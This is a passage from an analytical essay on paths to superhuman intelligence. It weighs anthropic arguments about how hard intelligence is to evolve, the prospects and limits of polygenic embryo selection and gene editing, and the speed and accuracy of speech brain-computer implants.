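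Luck would also affect how much computation it takes to copy evolution. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, a faithful simulation would need about a million attempts. Erdil allowed for this by raising Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP to as much as 10^47.

### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explained the two main positions with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this and then learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

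Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers who actually exist in your "reference class", such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. The chance of being in the first ten rooms is 1 after heads but only 10/1,000 after tails, so once you see the number the probability of heads is

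(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before you see your number you should think tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning that you are in the first ten rooms then favors heads by the same factor, so the two outcomes end up equally likely.

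| Rule | Probability of heads before seeing the room number | Probability of heads after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

SIA is less strange than it may look. Shulman compared it to a radio show that tosses a coin, then phones one random number if it lands heads or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should suspect tails. The cases differ because people who miss the call still exist, whereas people who aren't created in God's Coin Toss never exist. The two sides disagree largely about whether this difference matters.

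### Why SIA nearly settles the matter

Under SSA, with all evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence does not favor either scenario. Under SIA, it overwhelmingly favors Non-hard Intelligence, which would produce about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so SIA multiplies its odds by that factor. Shulman and Bostrom noted that even if all other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence, a follower of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

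However, SIA does not favor the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. We live on an old planet and see no aliens, and fewer observers would be in that position if intelligence arose quickly everywhere. Also, if advanced civilizations can run simulations with conscious inhabitants, most observers like us might be simulated, and the number of simulated observers would depend on how much computing material civilizations control. Once civilizations are common enough to use most of that material, making them more common adds few observers. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that, under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not rarer than that.

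Many people distrust this rule because it supports such strong conclusions with so little observation. It also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Philosophers call this the "presumptuous philosopher" problem, after an imagined philosopher who draws conclusions about the size of the universe without observational evidence.

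Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) give an extreme example in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. Alice, an imaginary woman who has spent her whole life in a jail cell, wonders what fraction of suitable planets develop life. She starts by giving equal probability to each factor of ten in that fraction. She then applies a rule proposed by Radford Neal in 2006, which resembles SIA here because it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance that someone with exactly her memories exists. She becomes 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets, although she has never seen a planet.

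Brewer and colleagues proposed a different rule, which also takes into account the chance that Alice, out of all M observers, is the one doing the reasoning. More observers make it more likely that someone like Alice exists, by a factor of M, but less likely that any given reasoner is Alice, by a factor of 1/M. The two cancel, leaving only the chance that anyone exists at all:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If there are N suitable planets and observers arise on each with probability p, our existence is strong evidence only against values of p far below 1/N.

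This counts against extreme versions of Hard Intelligence. The observable universe has perhaps 10^24 stars, so if the odds of intelligence evolving were one in 10^1000, it would almost certainly not exist unless the whole universe is vastly larger. But odds of one in 10^20 are easily consistent with intelligence existing, and would still mean that evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce it.

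The astronomer Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the existence of life on Earth is no evidence about how easily life begins. Given that we are here, the probability of life on Earth is 1 whether the origin of life is easy or hard, so Bayes' theorem leaves the probabilities of the two hypotheses unchanged. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) defends a reply by Whitmire, who draws on the "old evidence problem" in the philosophy of science. Scientists often test a theory against known facts by working out how probable those facts would have been beforehand. Life on Earth would have been more probable if life begins easily, so on this view it is evidence after all. The reply would be convincing if somebody had picked Earth before knowing whether it would have life. But we picked it because we live on it, and the two rules differ on how to correct for that.

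### Clever animals outside our ancestry

Followers of SSA can still learn from evolution if they use facts that the selection effect does not guarantee. Suppose sonar evolves either on 1% of planets with intelligent observers or on all of them. Finding sonar on Earth multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis relative to the first by 100, by the same arithmetic as in God's Coin Toss.

Observers must find that everything essential to intelligence evolved at least once among their own ancestors, but they need not find that any of it evolved twice. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same trait independently, is therefore useful evidence about how easily intelligence evolves.

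Octopuses are the most distant example, since their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses have large brains, use tools and learn quickly. Moravec described a film in which an octopus repeatedly examined a corked fishbowl with a lobster inside, returned to its lair each time, and finally came out and pulled the cork.

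Crows and ravens split from our lineage about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split from our lineage about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number. According to Moravec, elephants wearing bells have stuffed the bells with mud before sneaking into plantations to steal bananas.

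These cases make some versions of Hard Intelligence very unlikely. The probability that intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways it could be hard, and learning and tool use no longer look like likely obstacles for an animal that already has neurons. But Shulman and Bostrom listed several places where extraordinary luck could still hide:

- **Shared surroundings.** All these animals evolved on the same planet, which may be unusually favorable.
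- **Shared ancestry.** The wormlike ancestor already had neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom treated nervous systems as having evolved only once. It may also have had some less visible advantage. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that the common ancestor already had.
- **Brains that do not scale.** An octopus's brain may work in a way that evolution cannot extend to human level, just as a chess program does not become a general thinker with further improvement.
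- **The last stretch.** No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, so that step itself could be the hard one.

Birds and primates have differently organized cortices, but when AI Impacts had people compare the two groups' behavior, the participants did not judge either group more intelligent. So more than one kind of brain can support fairly advanced behavior, although this does not show that a bird's brain could scale up into something like ours.

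The absence of a second human-level species is weaker evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve than it seems. Humans may have prevented rivals from evolving by taking over the role of dominant tool user, and may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction. If the first intelligent species usually blocks or eliminates its rivals, most civilizations will find no other intelligent species on their planet, even if such intelligence evolves easily.

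### Carter's hard steps

Timing is the other main evidence under SSA. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years, so we arrived about four fifths of the way through the planet's habitable period.

Carter thought the timing of our evolution suggested that intelligence is rare. The time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence depends on biology, while the Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics, so he considered it unlikely in advance that the two would be similar. If evolution typically needed far less time than the Sun allows, we should have appeared when Earth was much younger. If it typically needs far more, intelligence fails to evolve on nearly every planet, but where it does evolve, it must do so within the available time and will often appear late. Because we appeared late, Carter favored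 the view that evolution typically needs far more time than it has.

He suggested that a few "hard steps" cause the delay. Each is essential and typically takes longer than the planet's whole habitable period. If a step has a small, constant chance of happening per year, its chance of happening within t years is roughly proportional to t, and the chance of completing n such steps in sequence is proportional to t^n. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period T, the share that have already succeeded by time t is therefore

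(t/T)^n

With t = 4.5 billion years and T = 5.6 billion, the formula gives:

| Hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth did |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 20 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 3 in 10 billion |

In a simulation by the economist Robin Hanson, intelligence had a 21% chance of evolving as early as it did on Earth if seven hard steps were needed. The timing nearly rules out dozens of hard steps, since we would then expect to find ourselves much closer to the end of Earth's habitable period. Shulman estimated that the number is probably between zero and seven.

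We can learn much less from timing about how hard each step was. Hanson compared evolution to a thief with one hour to pick five locks that normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In one successful attempt, the thief opened the three hardest in about 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. A lock that normally took a million years would look the same, because we see only the attempts in which the thief finished within the hour. A single step with odds of one in 10^20 would therefore fit the record as well as a moderately hard one.

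When the hard steps occurred matters more for AI than how hard they were. If there were only a few, the gaps between them would average around a billion years, so two are very unlikely to fall within the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Shulman thought it unlikely that more than one had occurred since the first primates. If the hard steps were the origin of life or of multicellular life, engineers can ignore them because they already have computers.

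This reasoning does not rule out the possibility that, on most planets, an early type of nervous system spreads quickly and blocks better designs, even though it could never support human-level intelligence. Few planets would then produce human-level intelligence, but on those that did, it would not take unusually long to evolve. We therefore cannot tell from how long it took on Earth whether our ancestors were lucky in the kind of neurons they inherited.

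### The case for no hard steps

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in February 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues proposed that there may have been no hard steps. They examined the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between these events average 0.84 billion years, roughly as Carter's model predicts.

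Mills and colleagues attributed our late arrival to conditions on Earth. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere reached that level permanently only about 400 million years ago, so people could have lived on Earth for just the last 9% of its history. Complex cells and animals also had to wait for oxygen, though they needed much less. Carter had rejected the idea that intelligence normally evolves quickly because he could think of nothing that would have delayed it so long on Earth. A slow rise in oxygen would explain the delay.

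They also questioned the evidence that the steps were improbable, which is mainly that each seems to have happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving recognizable fossils. For example, plants and algae can photosynthesize because an ancestral cell absorbed bacteria over a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this event was unique, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out long ago, we would probably know nothing about them. In other cases, the first lineage to succeed may have taken all the available space or changed the environment so that no other lineage could take the same step.

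Our late arrival would then no longer be a puzzle, and the main evidence under SSA that intelligence is rare would disappear. Mills and colleagues did not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they allowed that a planet might need unusual starting conditions to build up oxygen at all. That would make intelligence rare in the universe but no harder to engineer, because engineers do not have to wait for oxygen to build up.

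Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, granted that each known step might have waited for the right conditions, but objected that this leaves two facts unexplained. First, the gaps between the steps are similar in length to one another and to the billion years or so that Earth will remain habitable. Carter's model predicts this similarity, which would otherwise be a coincidence. Second, we see no civilizations spreading across the sky, from which Hanson infers that they appear only about once per million galaxies.

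The even spacing is suggestive but not strong evidence of hard steps. Researchers chose the five candidates from longer lists, and some of them, including Hanson, had already proposed even spacing as a sign of a hard step, so the way they chose the candidates partly produced the pattern. The empty sky is better evidence that something is rare, but the rare thing could be planets with the right conditions or civilizations that survive long enough to spread, and neither would show that intelligence is hard to evolve.

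Researchers have also debated how quickly life began. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) allows that intelligence may always take billions of years to evolve, in which case any observers must find that life on their planet started early. Even so, the early start favors a rapid origin over a slow one by a factor of at least T/2t, where t is the time before the first traces of life. If T is 5.4 billion years, the factor is about 4 when t is 0.7 billion and about 13 when it is 0.2 billion. Brewer and colleagues found that a slow origin cannot be ruled out if one starts with a wide enough range of rates. This debate matters little for AI, because building a computer does not require creating life.

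*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers a more relevant candidate for a hard step, symbolic language, alongside the genetic code. Carter originally named a similar pair, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development. If language was the hard step, it occurred in the short stretch of evolution that no other species has completed. But engineers did not have to repeat it, because language models learn from text people have already written.

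### From evolution to engineers

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect does not severely weaken the argument. Under SIA the objection fails completely, because our existence strongly supports step 2. Under SSA the evidence is mixed and gives step 2 perhaps moderate support, mostly for the period after nervous systems appeared. That period matters most for AI if the important discoveries were about how to organize a brain. If they were about neurons themselves, octopus intelligence adds little support for step 2, because octopuses inherited neurons from the same ancestor as we did.

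Even a proof that intelligence evolves easily would not establish step 3. Shulman treated evolution as an upper bound on the difficulty of engineering intelligence because people can plan, use theory and search deliberately, while evolution relies on random changes. People made fire, supersonic aircraft and nuclear reactors, which are hard for evolution to produce. But evolution also had far more time and far larger populations, and the advantage of deliberate search varies from problem to problem. For example, bacteria have been copying themselves from simple chemicals for more than three billion years, and engineers have not built a machine that can do the same.

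The argument is weakest as a guide to dates. People had the example of birds throughout history but built no working airplane until 1903. The example was not enough because, by Moravec's own account, flying was "heartbreakingly difficult" without an engine that was powerful for its weight. His early date for AI likewise depended on the falling price of computing power. Chalmers, who allowed that AI could take centuries, acknowledged that every path to it had so far proved surprisingly difficult.

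The best evidence about how easily engineers can produce intelligence now comes from the systems they have built. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom had to leave open how quickly AI researchers could find new methods. Since then, researchers have trained networks that solve open problems in mathematics, using far less computation than the evolution anchor. This success would be equally informative even if the chance of human intelligence evolving had been one in 10^20.

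## Raising human intelligence through genetics

Vinge's fourth route to superhuman intelligence was to improve the natural human intellect, and the hardware argument has a genetic version that supports this route. The cost of reading DNA has fallen even faster than the cost of computing. Cheap DNA tests let researchers compare genomes with test scores across huge numbers of people, and so predict intelligence from genes. Once they can do that, the argument goes, parents will be able to choose embryos with favorable genes, or doctors to edit the genes directly.

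From 2001 to 2022, the US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome, which means reading almost all of its DNA letters.

| Date | Cost per genome | Halving time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | – |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | 1.6 years |
| January 2012 | $7,700 | 5 months |
| May 2022 | $525 | 2.7 years |

The cost fell about 180,000-fold in all, mostly during the roughly four years when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. Between 2012 and 2022 it fell more slowly than the price-performance of AI chips is improving now. Manufacturers have cut prices further since, and Ultima Genomics advertised an $80 genome in 2025. That price mainly covers chemicals and supplies, whereas the institute's figures also included labor and machines.

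Further cuts in the price of reading DNA would make little difference to the argument, because the difficult steps come afterwards. Predicting a trait requires testing only the places where people's DNA commonly differs. The writer Gwern Branwen put the cost of one such test at about $20 in 2016 in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*.

### Predicting intelligence from DNA

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. To find them, researchers take each common variant in turn and check whether people who carry it score a little higher or lower on cognitive tests than people who don't. They then combine the results into a polygenic score:

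score = Σ (estimated effect of a variant × number of copies the person has)

A person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of each genetic variant, because people inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent. Researchers judge a polygenic score by how much of the variance in test results it explains among people who were not in the study used to build it. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk et al., 2019) used a score that explained 4.3% of the variance in cognitive ability among young Greek men. By 2025, the best scores explained up to 11% among unrelated people, according to *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* (Lin, Procopio et al., 2025).

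Part of that accuracy is useless for choosing embryos. Parents who carry variants linked to high test scores also tend to give their children a different home and schooling, so a genetic score partly predicts the family a child grows up in. Embryos from one couple would all grow up in the same family, so the score is useful only to the extent that it predicts differences between siblings. For cognitive traits, it usually predicts these less well than differences between unrelated people.

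*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) reports the best published result for siblings. It tested a new polygenic score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large medical database. The score explained 16.4% of the variance in results on a short reasoning test among unrelated people, and 12.6% (a correlation of 0.355) when the researchers compared only siblings.

The test had just 13 questions, and people who took it twice got results that correlated at only 0.61. To estimate how well the score predicts ability itself, rather than performance on one short test, the researchers divided by the square root of that figure:

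0.355 / √0.607 ≈ 0.456

With a smaller sample of American children added, the estimate was 0.448, or 20% of the variance. The correction is standard and suits this purpose because an embryo's genes affect its future ability, not its luck on the day of a test. But the score belongs to a commercial product. The researchers kept the details of how they built it secret, and outsiders can't check its accuracy. It also works less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original, mostly European sample. Among American children, its effect was about a third smaller in African Americans than in European Americans.

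The critical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* cites a 2022 study of siblings in which common variants accounted for only 14% of the variance in IQ, and treats this as the most that any such score could explain. That figure is not corrected for noise in the tests, and the comparable figure for the new score is 12.6%. If the tests in the 2022 study were equally noisy, the corrected limit would be about 23%. With either limit, the best scores may already be close to the most that common variants can explain. If so, larger studies would have to find rare variants to improve the scores much further.

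### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection adds one step to in vitro fertilization (IVF):

1. Doctors collect eggs from the mother and fertilize them. A typical cycle produces three to eight viable embryos.
2. After about five days, an embryologist removes a few cells from each embryo.
3. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells and calculates a polygenic score for each embryo.
4. Doctors transfer the embryo with the highest score to the uterus. If it fails to develop, they try the next one.

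The child is one the couple could have had anyway, and the procedure only makes a high-scoring one more likely. The average gain over choosing at random is

expected gain = E(n) × S × r

E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. S is the spread among siblings in IQ points. The correlation between the score and the trait, r, equals the square root of the share of the trait's variance that the score explains.

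Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, set S at 7.5 points. One can derive this figure by assuming that genes with simple additive effects account for half the variance in IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 and so a variance of 225. Half of that is 112.5, and half of the genetic variance lies between siblings, which leaves 56, whose square root is 7.5. With ten embryos, E(n) is 1.54, and perfect prediction of the genetic differences would add

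1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points

A score that captured a tenth of the variance would have an r of 0.32 and add about 3.6 points.

Companies usually measure accuracy against all the differences in IQ between siblings, including those that genes don't cause. Siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of roughly 10.6 points, assuming half of the total variance lies within families. Nucleus Genomics, an American company that sells embryo screening, reported in September 2026 that its model explained about 19% of the variation between siblings. For ten embryos, the formula gives 1.54 × 10.6 × √0.19, or 7.1 points. The company's own estimate is 7.2, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. Nucleus also quotes a difference of 14.3 points between the best and worst of the ten embryos.

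| Embryos | E(n) | Gain with perfect genetic prediction | Gain if the score captures a tenth | Gain at Nucleus's reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 5.9 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 7.7 | 15.0 |

The returns from selecting among more embryos diminish quickly. A hundred times as many embryos only doubles the gain, or multiplies it by 1.7 under the rougher formula used by Karavani and colleagues. Better scores help more, but r, their correlation with intelligence, can't exceed 1. Nothing in the formula grows exponentially the way computing power does, however cheap sequencing becomes.

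The result for any one child is also very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues considered a couple of average IQ who choose among ten embryos using a genetic score that explains 15% of the variance in IQ. The chosen child's IQ would have a 95% chance of falling between 88 and 125, compared with 73 to 127 without selection, and about a one in four chance of being below 100. They also tested a height score on 28 large families whose children had grown up. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reported that the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five.

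Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting among five embryos would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average, and selecting among ten by about 3. They concluded that the method had limited use, but calculated that a genetic score explaining four times as much variance would double the gain. If the 2026 figures are right, scores now explain that much variance.

Couples gain less than the formula predicts, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. When Branwen modeled these losses using data from IVF patients, the expected gain with the scores available in 2016 fell from about 3 points to between 0.4 and 0.7.

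None of this comes close to producing a superhuman system. Selection at Nucleus's reported accuracy would raise the IQ of an average couple's child from 100 to 107, while the most intelligent of 8 billion people would score around 195 if IQ followed a normal curve all the way up. Selection could still matter to a society that used it widely, because raising everyone's IQ by 7 points would make people above 145 about four times as common. Shulman and Bostrom expected "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years, with larger ones building up over several generations.

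### Repeating the selection before birth

Shulman proposed in 2009 that laboratories could fit many generations of selection into a few years. In this method, called iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would choose the best embryos from a group, grow their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat the process. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes Shulman and Bostrom as allowing six months or less for the eggs and sperm to mature. The bioethicist Sparrow (2013) called the same idea "in vitro eugenics".

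Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ten rounds of choosing one embryo in ten could add up to 130 IQ points, assuming perfect prediction. At the accuracy Nucleus reports, each round would add about 7 points at first, so ten rounds would add at most about 70. If the donors' children would average 130 without selection, about five years of laboratory work might then produce descendants with IQs near 200, slightly above the present human maximum.

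The true gain would probably be smaller. Selection uses up the genetic variation it depends on, and a polygenic score becomes less accurate as chromosomes recombine, because many of the variants it counts have no effect themselves and are only near variants that do. A laboratory would also need many unrelated donors to avoid inbreeding, and the final child would be only distantly related to any of them, which many parents might not want.

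Nobody can yet carry out even one round in humans. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues in Japan turned cells from mouse tails into eggs entirely in a dish, and some of the eggs produced healthy mice. Making eggs from human cells has been much harder. In September 2025 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon placed the nuclei of human skin cells in donated eggs and induced them to discard half their chromosomes. About 9% of the 82 eggs developed for six days after fertilization, but their chromosomes were abnormal. The method also uses up a donated egg for each new one, so it would not provide the hundreds of eggs that large-scale selection needs.

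The reference entry *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells. The genetic argument has an excellent trend for the part that is already cheap, but none for this step, which is still missing. Branwen notes that stem cell research has no clear cost curve to extrapolate, and that human cloning, which people once expected soon, has never happened as far as anyone knows.

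### Editing genes

Editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, usually with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. Editing could produce large gains without many embryos and add variants that neither parent has.

The difficulty is that each change does so little. Suppose 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, each of them is as common as its alternative, and together they account for half the variance in IQ. If one copy of a favorable variant adds a points, the genetic variance is

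10,000 × ½ × a² = 112.5

and a is 0.15 points. Adding 15 points would take 100 successful changes. Some real variants have larger effects than this, but researchers often know only that a stretch of DNA predicts test scores, not which letter in it is responsible. Each edit also risks damaging something else, and so far nobody can safely make more than a few in an embryo.

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018. He had disabled a single gene to try to make twin girls resistant to HIV. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In a 2020 survey of national policies, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it. In the United States, Congress has repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering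 applications for trials of such pregnancies.

### What clinics may offer

The law on selecting embryos is much looser. British law allows embryo screening only to prevent serious disease, as the Progress Educational Trust explains, while some other countries have no specific rules. American companies openly sell predictions of intelligence. Nucleus offers predictions of intelligence, height and eye color alongside screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

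The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not offer polygenic screening of embryos because there is too little evidence that it is safe and effective. It also concluded that choosing nonmedical traits such as intelligence is outside the scope of reproductive medicine. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo that would have the highest IQ. The division recommended that the company change or drop some of its claims, and Radar Digital reported that Nucleus would appeal. Nobody has yet followed children born after selection for intelligence to see whether the predicted gains appear, and doing so would take many years.

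In the surveys that *Iterated embryo selection* collects, between 13% and 28% of the public approved of screening embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that IVF had similarly low approval until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that opinion then changed quickly.

### Pearce's biological explosion

Good imagined a machine that designs better machines. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher Pearce (2012) proposed a biological equivalent, in which people who improve their own intelligence become better at improving it further.

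Pearce expected an intelligence explosion to come from adults editing the genes in their own cells. They would start with single genes and move on to hundreds, using software that lets people do this without understanding it in detail. They might also grow new neurons and enlarge their skulls to make room for them. Each improvement would help them make the next. He thought inherited changes, including those made to embryos, would add up over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, which would be momentous but "not a BioSingularity".

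Pearce restricted the explosion to adults because of the time between human generations. If people have children at 25, a genetic improvement program gets one cycle every 25 years. If the price-performance of AI chips doubled every 1.7 years, it would improve about 27,000-fold in that time. Even if electricity prices stopped ordinary chips well short of that, the change would be far larger than one generation of embryo selection could bring. *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (Pearce, 2020) draws the same contrast between brains, which evolve over thousands of years or more, and hypothetical software minds that could quickly copy, edit and debug themselves.

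Iterated embryo selection shortens the time between generations, but the resulting children would still take as long to grow up. If the first birth from stem cell eggs came in 2033 and the first child of iterated selection were born seven years later, that child would turn 25 in 2065. Only then could anyone judge the method by an adult's achievements. Genetic methods that begin with embryos are therefore very unlikely to produce a superhuman mind before AI does, unless AI progress stops for decades.

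Editing adults' genes avoids the wait but has other problems. Many of the genes that affect intelligence act while the brain is forming, so changing them in an adult may have little effect. An edit would also have to reach a large share of the brain's neurons. Pearce expected methods of delivering genes to cells to improve greatly, but better delivery would not rebuild circuits that formed in childhood.

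Testing is a further difficulty. Pearce acknowledged that proper trials would take decades, that ethics committees would block most of them, and that people's genetic differences make results hard to compare. He concluded that enthusiasts would experiment on themselves without permission. But runaway improvement depends on finding out which changes worked, and people who each edit many genes at once, with no comparison group, would learn this slowly. Some of the changes would also do harm. In Pearce's own example, researchers gave a strain of mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but also became more sensitive to pain.

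Pearce expected AI to speed up the work by simulating the effects of edits before anyone tried them. But a simulation good enough to replace decades of trials would require very capable AI, and machines would then be driving the intelligence explosion. Pearce also favored the biological route because he doubted that digital computers can be conscious, and he counted understanding conscious experience as part of full superintelligence. That doubt doesn't give biology an advantage if superintelligence is defined only by what a system can do, as Chalmers defined it.

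### Beyond the present human range

All estimates of large genetic gains assume that effects measured among living people keep adding up beyond the measured range. With the 10,000 equal variants above, a person could have up to 20,000 favorable copies. The average is 10,000 and the standard deviation is only 71, so hardly anyone is more than a few hundred copies from the average. If the effects kept adding up, someone with every favorable copy would be 10,000 × 0.15, or 1,500 IQ points above average. The physicist Stephen Hsu similarly argued in 2014 that an improvement of 100 standard deviations might be possible. Shulman and Bostrom more cautiously put the limit between 100 and 300 points.

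A figure like 1,500 mainly shows that the assumption must fail somewhere. The IQ scale also loses its meaning well before 1,500, because it ranks people against each other. An IQ of 200 would correspond to about one person in 76 billion, so no test could be calibrated for it.

Breeders have moved many traits far outside their original range by selecting among ordinary variants. A University of Illinois experiment begun in 1896 raised the oil content of corn from about 5% to over 20%. At eight weeks old, chickens of a 2005 commercial breed weighed more than four times as much as chickens of a 1957 breed raised on the same feed. These gains continued for dozens of generations, which suggests that genetic effects can be fairly additive over the first several standard deviations of a trait. But fast-growing chickens often have weak legs and failing hearts, because these did not keep up as breeders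 selected for weight. Raising intelligence may cause similar problems that don't appear in people who have only slightly more of the favorable variants than average.

The evidence from people is mixed and covers only the normal range of intelligence. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* found that the effect of its polygenic score did not depend noticeably on family income, parents' education or conflict at home, as a simple additive model predicts. In *The link between genes and kids' IQ shifts as they grow up*, Dolan (2026) reports on a British study of children from age 4 to 16, which found that the link between test scores and common variants associated with education became stronger with age, particularly among children with high scores. Taken at face value, this would mean that a linear model underestimates gains at the top. It could also mean that able teenagers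 find more stimulating surroundings, an effect that need not continue in people far more able than anyone around them.

Small extrapolations are much more reliable than large ones. Every common variant already exists in many healthy people, and a person who combined more of the variants that raise intelligence than anyone now alive might well qualify as a superhuman system. Superintelligence would require the effects of these variants to keep adding up tens of standard deviations above the average, in brains that still run on slow neurons. Neither the breeding experiments nor the human studies cover that range.

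## Joining living neurons to machines

Unlike genetic enhancement, a hybrid system joins living neural tissue to electronic parts. It might combine what brains do well with the speed and memory of computers. Researchers are working on two kinds: implants that link a person's brain to a computer, and neural cultures, which are layers or clumps of neurons grown in a dish and wired to electrodes. Some writers also count a person who works closely with an AI system as a hybrid, although that person's neurons connect to the machine only through eyes, ears and fingers.

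Chalmers counted both brains with implants and "extended minds", which rely on technology outside the head, as artificial. Either would be a superhuman AI by his definition if it were intelligent enough. But a child who read out a superhuman AI's answers might also qualify, even though the child's neurons would add nothing. A more useful standard requires the hybrid to be more intelligent than the most intelligent unaided person and to do better than its electronic part does alone. An implant user should also outperform the same person using the same computer through a keyboard.

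### Reading speech from the brain

Needle-like electrodes pushed into the cortex detect the spikes of individual neurons. Grids of electrodes laid on its surface cover a wider area but record the combined activity of many cells. A device inside a blood vessel requires less surgery but records a weaker signal. No method is best in every respect, as Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues explain in *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026).

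The longest test of a speech implant took place in the home of Casey Harrell, a man in his forties whom amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) had left paralyzed and barely able to speak. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Surgeons placed 256 needle electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls the muscles of speech. When Harrell tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then picks the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and the computer can read the sentence aloud in a copy of his former voice. The software keeps recalibrating itself because the signals drift over time.

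Researchers had to set up Harrell's brain-computer device for the first 280 days, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026). His caregivers then took over the setup, and he used the device almost daily. In nearly two years he produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. He rated 53% of his sentences as exactly right, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly right.

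Others have been faster but less accurate or more limited. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives the record as 78 words a minute, with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. A second team reached 62 words a minute with a large vocabulary, but got 24% of the words wrong, according to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026). Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes a 2026 study in which two people typed by attempting to move their fingers on a keyboard. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* puts the speed at about 22 words a minute.

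| Method | Words per minute | Words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, attempted typing (2026) | 22 | – |
| Implant, Harrell repeating sentences aloud | 31 | over 99% |
| Implant, Harrell repeating sentences silently | 50 | 96.5% |
| Implant, Harrell in daily life | 56 | – |
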